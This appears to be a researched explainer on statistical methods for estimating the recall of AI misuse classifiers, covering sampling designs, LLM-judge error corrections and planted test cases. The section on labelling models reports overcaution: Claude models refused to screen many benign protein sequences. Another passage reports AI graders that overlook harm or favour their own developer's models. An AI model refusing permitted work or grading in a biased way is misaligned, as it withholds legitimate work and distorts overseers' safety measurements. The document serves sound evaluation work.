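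Neyman allocation requires knowing the share of misuse in each stratum, which the team is trying to find out. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) tested a practical substitute, pilot allocation, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*. The team labels a fixed number of cases in each stratum, estimates σₕ from these, and then distributes the rest of its labels.

Wei and colleagues tried this on CivilComments, 1.7 million comments from news sites that people had labelled for toxicity. They hid the labels, built a crude filter from ten keywords, and estimated how many toxic comments the filter had let through. A language model sorted the comments into strata. The best designs needed as few as half the labels that a simple random sample needed, and the worst saved none. They recommend strata of equal size and pilot allocation. They also point out that a poor sorting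 model makes the sample less efficient but can't bias the estimate, because people label the sampled cases.

In that simulation, 4.1% of the comments that got past the filter were toxic. Misses on the invented service are about a hundred times rarer, and pilot allocation can backfire when misses are that rare. A pilot of 50 conversations from the remainder would almost certainly find no misuse. The method adds one imaginary positive case and one imaginary negative case to each pilot to avoid giving any stratum zero labels. The remainder would then appear to contain one miss in 52 conversations, although the true rate is about one in 13,600. The team would typically send all but about 80 of its 5,000 labels to the remainder, and the standard error would rise to around 225, which is worse than for an equal split. Wei and colleagues found that larger pilots help when the content is rare, but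 in the rarest setting they tried (0.28%), a good estimate still took tens of thousands of labels.

Stratifying the sample by language is the obvious way to compare recall across languages. A simple random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations would include about 1,000 that are not in English, and these would contain one miss on average. If the team drew 2,500 conversations in English and 2,500 in other languages, it would find on average 0.5 misses in English and 2.5 in other languages. Estimated recall in other languages would be 56% if the team found two misses there and 46% if it found three. That is enough to suspect a problem, but far too few misses to estimate recall in each of the many bins of a selection function.

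### When the sample finds no misses

Under the equal split, the team will most likely find no misses among the 2,500 items it labels in the remainder, because the expected number is only 0.18. It would then estimate that the remainder contains no misses and that recall is about 85%. That estimate is near the truth, but the team can't tell this from its sample.

If a share r of the remainder were misuse, the chance of finding none in 2,500 draws would be (1 − r)²⁵⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.12%, so the 95% upper bound is 0.12% of 978,496, or about 1,170 misses. Even if the team knew that the top 1% contained 288 misses, recall could be as low as 1,640 / (1,640 + 288 + 1,170), or 53%. If the team instead labeled the 4,173 items that Neyman allocation assigns to the remainder and again found no misses, the bound would be about 700 misses and recall could be as low as 62%.

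A better second score wouldn't lower this bound much. It would move more of the misses into the top stratum, where counting them takes fewer labels, but the team would still have to label some of the other 978,000 conversations to show that they contain few misses.

### Intervals for recall

The usual uncertainty range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the simple random sample, that is −163 to 883 misses, and a negative number of misses would mean a recall above 100%.

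Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, compared several better methods. He was studying document search for lawsuits, where a party may have to find every relevant document among millions and needs to know how many it has missed. The method he recommends starts with a beta-binomial distribution, with both parameters set to 0.5, for the number of relevant documents in each of two groups, retrieved and unretrieved. It updates these distributions with the sample, draws many pairs of totals from them, and calculates recall for each pair. The interval is the middle 95% of these recall values.

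The table applies this method to a random 5,000 of the invented service's unflagged conversations, assuming that experts have also read every flag.

| Misses found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0 | 100% | 77% to 100% |
| 1 | 29% | 198 | 89% | 64% to 99% |
| 2 | 27% | 395 | 81% | 56% to 95% |
| 3 | 16% | 593 | 73% | 51% to 91% |
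| 4 | 7% | 791 | 67% | 47% to 86% |

All five intervals contain the true value of 82%, but each is at least 23 percentage points wide. A developer that published only the estimate could report anything from 67% to 100%, depending on which sample it drew.

Small samples also tend to make recall look too high. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000, so its recall is 25%. Estimates based on 100 labels each from the retrieved and unretrieved documents average 31%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own system a reason to keep the sample small. If the invented service labelled only 500 unflagged conversations, it would have an 83% chance of finding no misses and could report an estimated recall of 100%. Publishing the interval removes most of this incentive, because an interval from 500 labels would be wide enough to show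 how uncertain the estimate is.

A team with a fixed budget also has to decide how many labels to spend on flagged cases. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked this out for Yahoo Mail, which sorts emails into categories such as travel and invoices. They show that the recall estimate is most precise when

flagged labels / unflagged labels = √(odds of a true case among unflagged / odds of a true case among flagged)

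In Shang and colleagues' illustrative example, a random sample of 5,000 emails gives a recall estimate of 56.1%, plus or minus 6.2 percentage points. The best design for estimating recall samples flagged emails at about 1.8 times the rate of the others. Shang and colleagues generally recommend sampling flagged emails more heavily than that, because it makes the recall estimate only slightly worse and the precision estimate much better. For the invented service, the formula would assign only about 225 of 5,000 labels to flagged conversations.

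For a classifier much like the one in the example, Shang and colleagues calculate that 4,605 labels would reduce the margin for recall to 5 points. To get the same margin on the invented service, experts would have to read a simple random sample of about 84,000 unflagged conversations, even after reading every flagged one. At two minutes each, that would take 2,800 hours. The sample has to be larger because misses are rarer on the invented service, where one in 2,700 unflagged conversations is misuse. About one in 45 of the emails that Yahoo's classifier left out of the category belonged in it.

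### Recall under the Digital Services Act

A law could require companies to publish figures like these. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to report on their automated moderation at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Wei and colleagues argue that this wording is too vague because it doesn't specify a metric. A platform could report plain accuracy, and their ten-keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments.

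They propose that platforms report precision and recall. Low precision means that a platform removes a lot of lawful speech, and low recall means that it leaves a lot of illegal content up, so the two measures correspond to the rights that the law tries to balance. Some platforms already publish some of the data needed. Facebook, for example, has published estimates of how common hate speech is among the posts that users see, and recall can be calculated from such an estimate and the number of correct removals.

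The Act doesn't settle what counts as a true case. It covers both illegal content and content that breaks a platform's own rules, and those rules are much easier than the law to turn into instructions for labellers. It also doesn't specify which content to test on. A platform could use everything visible or only what users have reported, and Wei and colleagues note that people can report content for no good reason or out of malice.

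To show that recall reporting is feasible, they estimated what share of personal attacks moderators removed in six Reddit communities in December 2022. They labelled 400 visible comments from each community, 50 in each of eight strata. Recall ranged from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers had no full record of the removed comments and assumed that every removal was for a personal attack. That assumption matters most in r/legaladvice, where moderators removed 7.65% of all comments, many for being off topic. If only one removal in ten was for a personal attack, recall there would be about 34%. The data also mix removals by people with removals by software, while the legal reporting requirement covers only automated systems.

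The published intervals look too narrow as well. In r/legaladvice, an estimated 1.5% of visible comments were personal attacks, equivalent to six comments out of 400. The reported interval of 1.25% to 1.75% is equivalent to five to seven comments, but chance could easily produce three or ten. For a simple random sample, an exact interval would run from about 0.6% to 3.2%, and stratification would probably narrow it by only about a fifth. Wei and colleagues themselves calculated that estimating that community's rate to within 20% would take 5,027 labels. Their study still shows that an outsider can estimate recall with a few hundred labels per community, though less precisely than they report.

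### Many conversations from one account

So far the team has drawn individual conversations, but there are good reasons to draw whole accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across several sessions and accounts. An expert who reads one conversation from such an operation may see only a harmless request for help with a script, but is more likely to recognise the pattern after reading ten conversations from the same account.

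The drawback is that conversations from one account tend to be alike, so the tenth adds less information than the first. Survey researchers measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations drawn from each account, and ρ measures how similar conversations from the same account are, from 0 (no more alike than conversations from different accounts) to 1 (all the same). If the team reads ten conversations from each of 500 accounts and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 5,000 labels then give as much information as about 1,350 independent ones, and the standard error of the estimated misses rises from 267 to about 513. Reading two conversations from each of 2,500 accounts would lower the design effect to 1.3, but the team would lose most of the context.

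Sampling accounts instead of conversations also changes the design weights. If every account has the same chance of selection and the team reads ten conversations from each one selected, a conversation from an account with 1,000 of them is one-fiftieth as likely to be read as one from an account with 20, so it needs 50 times the weight. A team that leaves out these weights will mostly measure recall on light users. Flags also cluster, since one customer's automated system can set off hundreds at once.

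### Traffic that reviewers may not read

Some conversations can't be sampled because the developer has promised not to keep them. Under zero data retention, automated systems analyse prompts and responses and then discard them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Design weights can't correct for conversations that had no chance of being sampled, so a sample of the remaining traffic gives recall for that traffic only.

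Suppose that 300,000 of the invented service's million conversations come from zero-retention customers and include 600 of the 2,000 misuse cases. Recall on the readable traffic is 82%, or 1,148 out of 1,400. Overall recall could be anywhere from 57%, if the classifier catches none of the 600, to 87%, if it catches them all. The team has little reason to assume that recall is the same on both kinds of traffic, because business customers use chatbots for different work, often through their own software.

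Developers have begun to change which data they keep. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its model Fable 5, and then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for customers who could not accept it. With these safeguards, the data can stay in the customer's cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November 2026. OpenAI is testing a different system, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

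Both arrangements may catch more misuse, but estimating recall would still require a sample of unflagged conversations. Anthropic's version at least stores conversations that could be sampled. The customer's reviewers could label a few thousand random unflagged conversations and tell Anthropic only how many they read and how many were misuse. The announcement doesn't describe such an arrangement. A single customer's sample would probably contain no misses, so Anthropic would have to pool the counts from many customers.

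### What the flag rate can replace

Even when nobody may read the traffic, a developer can often count how much of it the classifier flags. With prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F

so the flag rate differs from F by π(R − F), which can't be more than π. When misuse is much rarer than false alarms, the flag rate is therefore almost the same as the false-positive rate, and no labels are needed. On the invented service, the two are 1.16% and 1.00%.

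The flag rate approximates the false-positive rate more closely when a classifier has a narrow target. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic system raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the earlier one is an increase over the refusals the model already made. If one conversation in 10,000 were misuse of the targeted kind, the false-positive rate would be between 0.37% and 0.38% for the earlier system and between 0.04% and 0.05% for the later one, whatever their recall. The drop in refusals is therefore good evidence that the later system has a lower false-positive rate, but it would look much the same whether recall had risen or fallen.

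## What if the reference labels are wrong?

Every estimate from a sample of traffic so far assumes that experts label correctly. Experts make mistakes, and they are slow, so a developer will be tempted to have a language model, which papers call an LLM judge, label the unflagged conversations. An LLM judge can label all of them, which removes the sampling error, but its labeling errors can far outnumber the cases of misuse that the classifier missed.

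Suppose the invented service runs a labelling model over all 988,380 unflagged conversations. The model correctly marks 95% of misuse (its sensitivity, another word for recall) and wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless conversations as misuse (a specificity of 99.5%). It marks 342 of the 360 real misses, but also 4,940 harmless conversations. The service would count all 5,282 as misses and estimate the classifier's recall as 1,640 / (1,640 + 5,282), or 24%, when the true recall is 82%.

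False positives and false negatives often partly cancel in an estimated rate when the two classes are of similar size. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests a judge that decides whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together shifted the estimated rate by only four percentage points. But on the invented service, the model can wrongly pass at most 360 misuse conversations, too few to cancel 4,940 false positives.

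The same arithmetic applies to human experts. If an expert finds all the misuse but wrongly labels one in a thousand harmless conversations as misuse, a random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations will contain about two real misses and five harmless conversations labelled as misuse, and estimated recall will be around 55%. A quick remedy is to have a second expert re-read every conversation that the first labelled as misuse, since there are only about seven.

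### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the labelling model's error rates are known, the team can work backwards from the number of marks to the number of misses. Write θ for the true share of misuse in the pile, q₁ for sensitivity, q₀ for specificity and p for the share that the model marks. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the marks consist of correctly marked misuse and wrongly marked harmless cases:

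p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

On the invented service, p is 5,282 / 988,380, or 0.5344%. Subtracting the 0.5% of false marks leaves 0.0344%, and dividing by 0.945 gives 0.0364%, which is 360 conversations. The correction gives the right answer only because we used the exact specificity.

| Specificity the team assumes | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
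|---|---|---|
| 99.45% | −163 | 111% |
| 99.50% | 360 | 82% |
| 99.55% | 882 | 65% |

An error of one harmless conversation in 2,000 is enough to make the number of misses negative.

In the catalogue study, the specificity for one catalogue rested on three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. Its judge got 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs right, a specificity of 96.8%, so any apparent rate below 3.2% produces a negative estimate, which the study replaces with zero. If a misuse classifier's estimated miss rate were negative, replacing it with zero would give a reported recall of 100% and hide a sign of a problem with the labels. The study's intervals do include the uncertainty in both error rates, because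 it redraws those rates 10,000 times along with the papers. A developer who uses the correction should do the same.

The invented service would need a very large calibration set, which is a set of expert-labelled cases used to measure the model's error rates. With 5,000 harmless conversations in that set, the Rogan-Gladen correction would estimate the number of misses with a standard error of about 1,040, even if sensitivity were known exactly. Counting misses in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, without using the model, gives a standard error of 267. The correction would need about 76,000 expert-labelled harmless conversations to match that.

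*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing the mix of true and false cases in the calibration set that gives the shortest interval. When misses are this rare, almost all the uncertainty comes from specificity, so the best mix for the invented service is nearly 900 harmless conversations for each misuse conversation. Developers tend to have the opposite kind of set, with plenty of known misuse.

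The correction also assumes that the labelling model has the same error rates on the unflagged conversations as on the calibration set. It may well not, because misuse that got past the classifier is probably harder to recognise than the misuse in the calibration set. If the model catches 95% of the misuse in the calibration set but only 50% of the misuse the classifier missed, it will mark about 5,120 unflagged conversations as misuse. The correction will then give an estimate of 189 misses, and estimated recall will be 90%.

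The correction also cannot help when a judge marks nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that evaluates automated transaction agents and finds about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one case the judge reported no defects, so reweighting its marks could not show how many there were. As an illustration, the study also calculates that if such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the assumed error rates. It treats even that range as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it measured recall per defect pattern and the correction needs recall per conversation turn.

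### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, avoids assuming anything about the labelling model's error rates. It measures the model's net error on a random subset of the same traffic and subtracts it. The estimate is

average machine label over all cases + average of (human label − machine label) over the audited subset

where a label is 1 for misuse and 0 for harmless. The invented service would proceed like this:

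1. The model labels all 988,380 unflagged conversations and marks 5,282, or 0.534%.
2. The team draws 5,000 of them at random, and experts label these without seeing the model's answers.
3. Suppose the model had marked 27 of the 5,000 and the experts find two misses. The average difference is (2 − 27) / 5,000, or −0.5%.
4. Adding the two averages gives 0.034%, or about 340 misses.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the model is, even if it marks every conversation or marks them at random. On average, a random subset has the same mean machine label as the whole pile, so the two machine terms cancel on average and leave the mean human label.

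It would make the result noisier, though. If the random 5,000 had happened to include 32 marked conversations and the same two misses, the estimate would have been −648 misses. For the invented service, the standard error is about 990, nearly four times what it would be without the model. The basic method saves labels only when the model makes fewer errors, roughly, than there are true cases, and here it makes 4,958 errors on a pile with 360 misses. This condition is easy to meet for common content. If 10% of posts broke a rule and a model mislabelled 3% of posts, with its errors evenly balanced, the method would need about a third as many expert labels.

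A refinement called PPI++ removes the danger of doing worse than with no model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes it as

estimate = human average in the audit + λ × (machine average over all cases − machine average in the audit)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the model out. The team chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. For the invented service, the best λ is about 0.065, which is also the share of the model's marks that are real misses. The table gives the standard error of the estimated misses with 5,000 expert labels and shows what a much more specific labelling model would change.

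| Method | Specificity 99.5% | Specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 267 | 267 |
| Rogan-Gladen, sensitivity known | 1,043 | 147 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 988 | 152 |
| PPI++, best λ | 258 | 137 |

With the better model, about 1,300 expert labels would be as useful as 5,000 without it. Using the ordinary model to label 988,380 conversations saves about 6% of the expert labels, which hardly justifies the effort.

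The audited subset has to come from the traffic that the team wants to measure. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had a separate audit of 288 cases but did not use it for prediction-powered inference, because the result would have depended on the scorer making the same errors on the audited cases as on the cases being measured. The Rogan-Gladen correction relies on that assumption, which lets a team reuse one calibration set month after month, whereas prediction-powered inference needs fresh expert labels each time the traffic changes.

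### Choosing what the experts read

A labelling model with thousands of false marks can still be very useful for deciding which conversations to give the experts. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck, Stewart and Wei proposed in 2023 for social scientists who label texts with language models, allows for this. Each case has a known chance π of going to an expert, and the chance can differ from case to case. The corrected label is

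machine label + (human label − machine label) / π

for the cases that an expert reads, and simply the machine label for the others.

Suppose experts read 2,500 of the 5,282 conversations that the model marked and 2,500 of the 983,098 that it passed. A marked conversation that the expert finds harmless gets a corrected label of −1.1, which cancels a similar conversation that nobody read. A harmful conversation that the model passed gets a corrected label of 393. These values add up to the right total on average, as other design weights do. The standard error falls below 90, compared with 258 for PPI++ with a simple random audit.

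The correction term has the same form as in prediction-powered inference, and both methods stay unbiased for the same reason. Egami and colleagues designed their method to produce corrected labels for use in a regression. A team could use these labels to study how the number of misses varies with language and length together, without treating the machine's raw labels as true. The method also trains a model to predict the expert's label from the machine's label and other attributes, which reduces the influence of unreliable machine labels, much as λ does.

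Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, compared ways to group cases before an audit. Language models had judged whether documents were relevant to a search, and the audit estimated how far the models agreed with people. The researchers tried grouping cases by the model's label, by the probability the model gave that label, and by several other measures of the model's confidence. The label predicted errors best in nearly every test, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of how well a statistical model explains an outcome) between 0.21 and 0.62, against 0.03 to 0.26 for the probability. Grouping cases this way cut the number of human labels needed for the same margin of error by up to 85%.

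Their sampling plan would not transfer directly to rare misuse because it samples each stratum in proportion to its size. Only about 27 of 5,000 labels would go to conversations that the invented service's model had marked. Their finding that the label is a good feature to sort by probably does transfer, since that model is wrong about 94% of the conversations it marks and almost none of those it passes.

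### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has run a system of this general kind every day for over a year. It estimates prevalence as the share of all views that went to content breaking a given policy (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A violating image with 10,000 views therefore counts 10,000 times as much as one with a single view.

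Each day the system draws posts with a chance proportional to

w = Cᵛ × (sᵍ + ε)

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and ε is a small constant that keeps low-scoring posts in the draw. The exponents v and g control how strongly views and risk affect the chance. When a post has no score yet, the system gives it the day's median, so new content is not left out. A language model then labels the sampled posts from a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. The estimate is

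prevalence = Σ (Cᵢyᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the post's chance of selection on each draw and yᵢ is the model's label. Here 1/pᵢ acts as the design weight, so a new scoring model should not shift the estimate, and staff check this at each update by comparing results from the old and new scores. The same daily sample also yields separate estimates by country, age of content and part of the site.

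This reweighting doesn't correct wrong labels. Before launching a metric, Pinterest tests the labelling model on a gold set, which is a set of posts labelled by policy experts. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and periodically repeats the test on new gold sets. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, within about 0.5%. Those figures suggest the model is about as good as the people it replaced, at less than a tenth of the cost. They don't include its false-positive rate on ordinary posts, which matters most when violations are rare.

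The paper offers the Rogan-Gladen correction, but in production Pinterest prefers to leave the metric uncorrected and watch the labelling model's error rates over time. Stable errors preserve a trend's direction but can hide its size. If the labelling model had the same error rates as the invented service's, and violations fell from 0.1% of views to 0.05%, the reported figure would fall from 0.59% to 0.55%, so a halving would look like an 8% drop. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how serious this problem is for any of its policies. The daily human reviews would supply the random audit that prediction-powered inference needs, without extra labelling.

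### Checking an AI grader against experts

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Its recommendations include validating AI graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that AI judges may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers, or prefer models from their own developer. A judge may also rate an answer safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful instructions. Separate guidance from Anthropic recommends reporting how often the grader agrees with experts, reading some transcripts by hand, and considering a grader model different from the one being tested.

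This advice is sound, but a single agreement figure has the same weakness as overall accuracy when misuse is rare. The invented service's labelling model agrees with a perfect expert on 99.5% of the unflagged conversations, but Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is only 0.12. Sensitivity and specificity, each with its interval and number of cases, would be more useful than either figure because readers could put them into the formulas above.

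Experts should also label before they see the grader's answer. In the catalogue study, the labelling form showed the grader's answer, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with it.

### When a model refuses to label

Some cases have no label, and whether a label is missing may depend on what it would have been. For example, if the model used for labelling was trained to refuse dangerous requests, it may refuse to label the conversations that the team most needs labelled.

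*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences for hazards. Of these, 482 were safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 were harmless controls. The table shows how often each model refused to judge and how the scoring of refusals affects its results.

| Model | Refused: toxin stand-ins / controls | Recall / false-positive rate, refusals dropped | Recall / false-positive rate, refusals count as hazard |
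|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 82.8% / 37.6% | 2.4% / 0% | 83.2% / 37.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 76.3% / 6.6% | 28.1% / 1.5% | 83.0% / 8.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.3% | 0% / 0.3% |

Sonnet identified two of the 83 toxin stand-ins that it didn't refuse to judge, a recall of 2.4%. Counting refusals as hazard calls multiplies Sonnet's recall by about 35 and Opus's by three. Ali and colleagues point out that a refusal is related to hazard but doesn't show that the model assessed the sequence. Haiku never refused and let every toxin stand-in through. It rejected only one sequence, a harmless one that it wrongly described as containing invalid letters.

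Missing answers distort the results less when they are unrelated to what the answer would have been. In a smaller test on 200 of the same sequences, 65 of DeepSeek-v4-flash's answers were missing, at nearly equal rates for toxin stand-ins and controls. Its recall was 78% on the sequences with an answer, and excluding the rest probably didn't distort that figure much.

Counting refusals as detections makes sense for a system that blocks whatever the model won't judge. But a team trying to count misses can get the wrong answer whether it drops refusals or counts them as misuse. Suppose the invented service has a labelling model that refuses half of the 360 misses and 0.1% of harmless conversations, and labels everything else correctly. If the team drops the 1,168 refusals, it finds 180 misses and estimates recall at 90%. If it counts them all as misuse, it finds 1,348 misses and estimates recall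 at 55%. Experts could get the right answer by reading all 1,168, which would take about 39 hours at two minutes each.

Experts also leave some conversations unlabeled, because they can't tell what the user wanted or can't follow the technical content. Suppose they review a random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations, find two cases of misuse, and mark another 50 as "unclear". Estimated recall is 81% if none of the 50 is misuse and 14% if all of them are. True recall is very likely closer to 81%, but the team can only show this by resolving the unclear cases.

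### When experts disagree

Some disagreements over labels come from slips, which a second reading will usually fix. Others arise because the policy doesn't settle the case. For example, a policy against helping with malware may leave unclear whether explaining how an old virus worked counts as help. More readings won't resolve that kind of disagreement, and a majority vote will hide the fact that the policy is unclear.

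Overall agreement also hides disagreement about which conversations are misuse. Suppose two experts read the same 5,000 unflagged conversations and each labels three as misuse, but only one conversation is labeled by both. They agree on 4,996 of the 5,000, or 99.9%, but on just one of the five that either of them called misuse. Kappa is 0.33. The figure to publish is one in five, with the counts, because the estimate of how much misuse the classifier missed depends entirely on those five conversations.

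It also helps to report how many labels would have to change to overturn a conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* does this for differences between test conditions, each based on 600 labels. Changing seven labels would erase one difference, while erasing two others would take 21 and 50 changes.

Where the policy is unclear, the team can report recall under both a narrow and a broad definition of misuse. Suppose a panel of three experts would divide the invented service's traffic as follows, with the majority's view matching the 2,000 misuse cases used so far.

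| A case counts as misuse if | True cases | Caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three experts say so | 1,200 | 1,104 | 92% | 10% |
| at least two say so | 2,000 | 1,640 | 82% | 14% |
| at least one says so | 3,000 | 1,940 | 65% | 17% |

Recall falls as the definition widens because the classifier catches a smaller share of the debatable cases than of the clear ones. Precision rises because some of the same 11,620 flags stop counting as false alarms. A developer could therefore justify publishing only the 92%, and a critic only the 65%.

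The broad definition, which counts a conversation as misuse if at least one expert says so, needs protection against labeling mistakes. If each expert mislabels one harmless conversation in a thousand as misuse, and their mistakes are independent, this definition would add nearly 3,000 mistaken cases among the unflagged conversations, far more than the 1,060 real misses under it. Before a case with only one vote counts as misuse, the expert who cast that vote should therefore review it and name the rule it breaks.

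## Can planted test cases reveal what is missed?

Planted cases are known examples of misuse that a team feeds to a misuse classifier to see whether it flags them. Because the team writes the cases itself, it knows the right label for each one before the test starts and can write as many as it needs. By contrast, experts who sample real traffic may read thousands of conversations to find two or three misses, and then disagree about one of them. Astronomers use the same method, which they call injection and recovery. They add artificial signals to real data, run the whole detection process as usual, and count how many of the signals it detects.

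The results can be very precise. If the classifier flags 360 planted cases out of 400, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) ≈ 0.03

or 3 percentage points. To find 400 real cases at the invented service's prevalence of 0.2%, experts would have to read about 200,000 random conversations. But this margin covers only chance, and planted cases may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

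### Artificial planets in Kepler's data

NASA's Kepler telescope monitored about 200,000 stars for nearly four years, and its software searched for the slight, regular dimming that occurs when a planet crosses in front of its star. In *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020) tested how many planets the software missed. They added the dimming from one simulated planet to the stored images of each of 146,295 stars, then ran the software again. They altered the pixels before the software measured any star's brightness, so every later step could lose the simulated signal just as it might lose a real one.

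The software recovered 45,281 of the simulated planets, or 31%. The researchers deliberately made many signals too weak to detect, to see how detection improves as signals get stronger, so the 31% isn't an estimate of recall for real planets. For quiet stars and orbits shorter than 350 days, their fitted curve gives a detection rate of about 20% at the software's threshold (a signal strength of 7.1), 85% at a strength of 10, and 97% for strong signals. Injecting a different mix of signals would change the 31% but not the curve, so astronomers can apply the curve to whatever mix of planets they think exists.

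Detection also depended on the star. The software found 97% of strong signals around the quietest stars and 90% around the noisiest, and noise explained most of the differences in detection between stars of different temperature, brightness and position in the field of view. Because each star received only one injected planet, the researchers could measure only averages over many stars. Separate experiments skipped the early processing steps to save computing time, which let the researchers inject about 600,000 signals into each of roughly 100 stars and identify the kind of noise that mattered.

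A simulated planet counted as recovered only if the software found roughly the right orbital period, or a simple multiple of it. A team testing a misuse classifier needs a similar rule, because the classifier may flag a planted fraud request for an unrelated reason, such as a swear word.

Kepler's software passed its detections to a second program, the Robovetter, which separated likely planets from false alarms. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017) describes running the recovered signals through the Robovetter, which gives a detection rate for both stages together. The project also injected nearly 44,000 signals that imitated common false alarms, to see whether the Robovetter would reject them. For a misuse classifier, the equivalent is a set of harmless cases that look like misuse. Detection rates changed between versions of Kepler's software, so the researchers repeated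 the experiment for almost every recent version.

### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's belongings and records whether the screener catches it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

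In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the threats projected into X-ray images. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, with at least 12 ratings for each. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the threat sat at an odd angle or seemed to pass through another object, or because no terrorist would have put it there (a gun on top of a small purse, for example). They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, and 8% when it was projected into a bag.

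Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so the researchers expect screeners to detect fewer than 88% of real ones. If the screeners had caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the others would be (88 − 34) / 66, or 82%. Even that may be too high, since the raters could report only flaws they consciously noticed, and few had seen a real bomb on the screen.

The hit rate is still useful for ranking screeners, because those who catch more projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. But planted cases may not rank classifiers as reliably.

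### Designing the test set

Experts can write the planted cases themselves or have a language model generate them from outlines. Either way, the team can choose how many cases go into each bin of the selection function. A sample of real misuse would leave the 600 bins considered earlier (ten languages, three lengths, four formats and five topics) nearly empty. But if the team wrote 20 requests on each topic and made a version of each request for all 120 combinations of language, length and format, it would have 12,000 cases, with 20 in every bin.

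Those 12,000 cases contain only 100 different requests, so the margins of error must allow for clustering, just as they must when several conversations come from one account.

Making several versions of each request also allows the team to compare matched pairs, in which only one attribute changes. Suppose it writes 400 harmful requests, each once as plain prose and once as a bulleted list, and gets these results:

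| | List flagged | List missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prose flagged | 330 | 30 |
| Prose missed | 10 | 30 |

Recall is 90% for prose and 85% for lists. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, ignores the 360 pairs where both versions had the same outcome and compares the two kinds of disagreement:

χ² = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If format made no difference, each of the 40 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about 0.2% of the time. The estimated gap is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. With two unrelated sets of 400 requests, the margin would be 4.6 points, and the team would need nearly 900 requests in each set to match the precision of the paired design.

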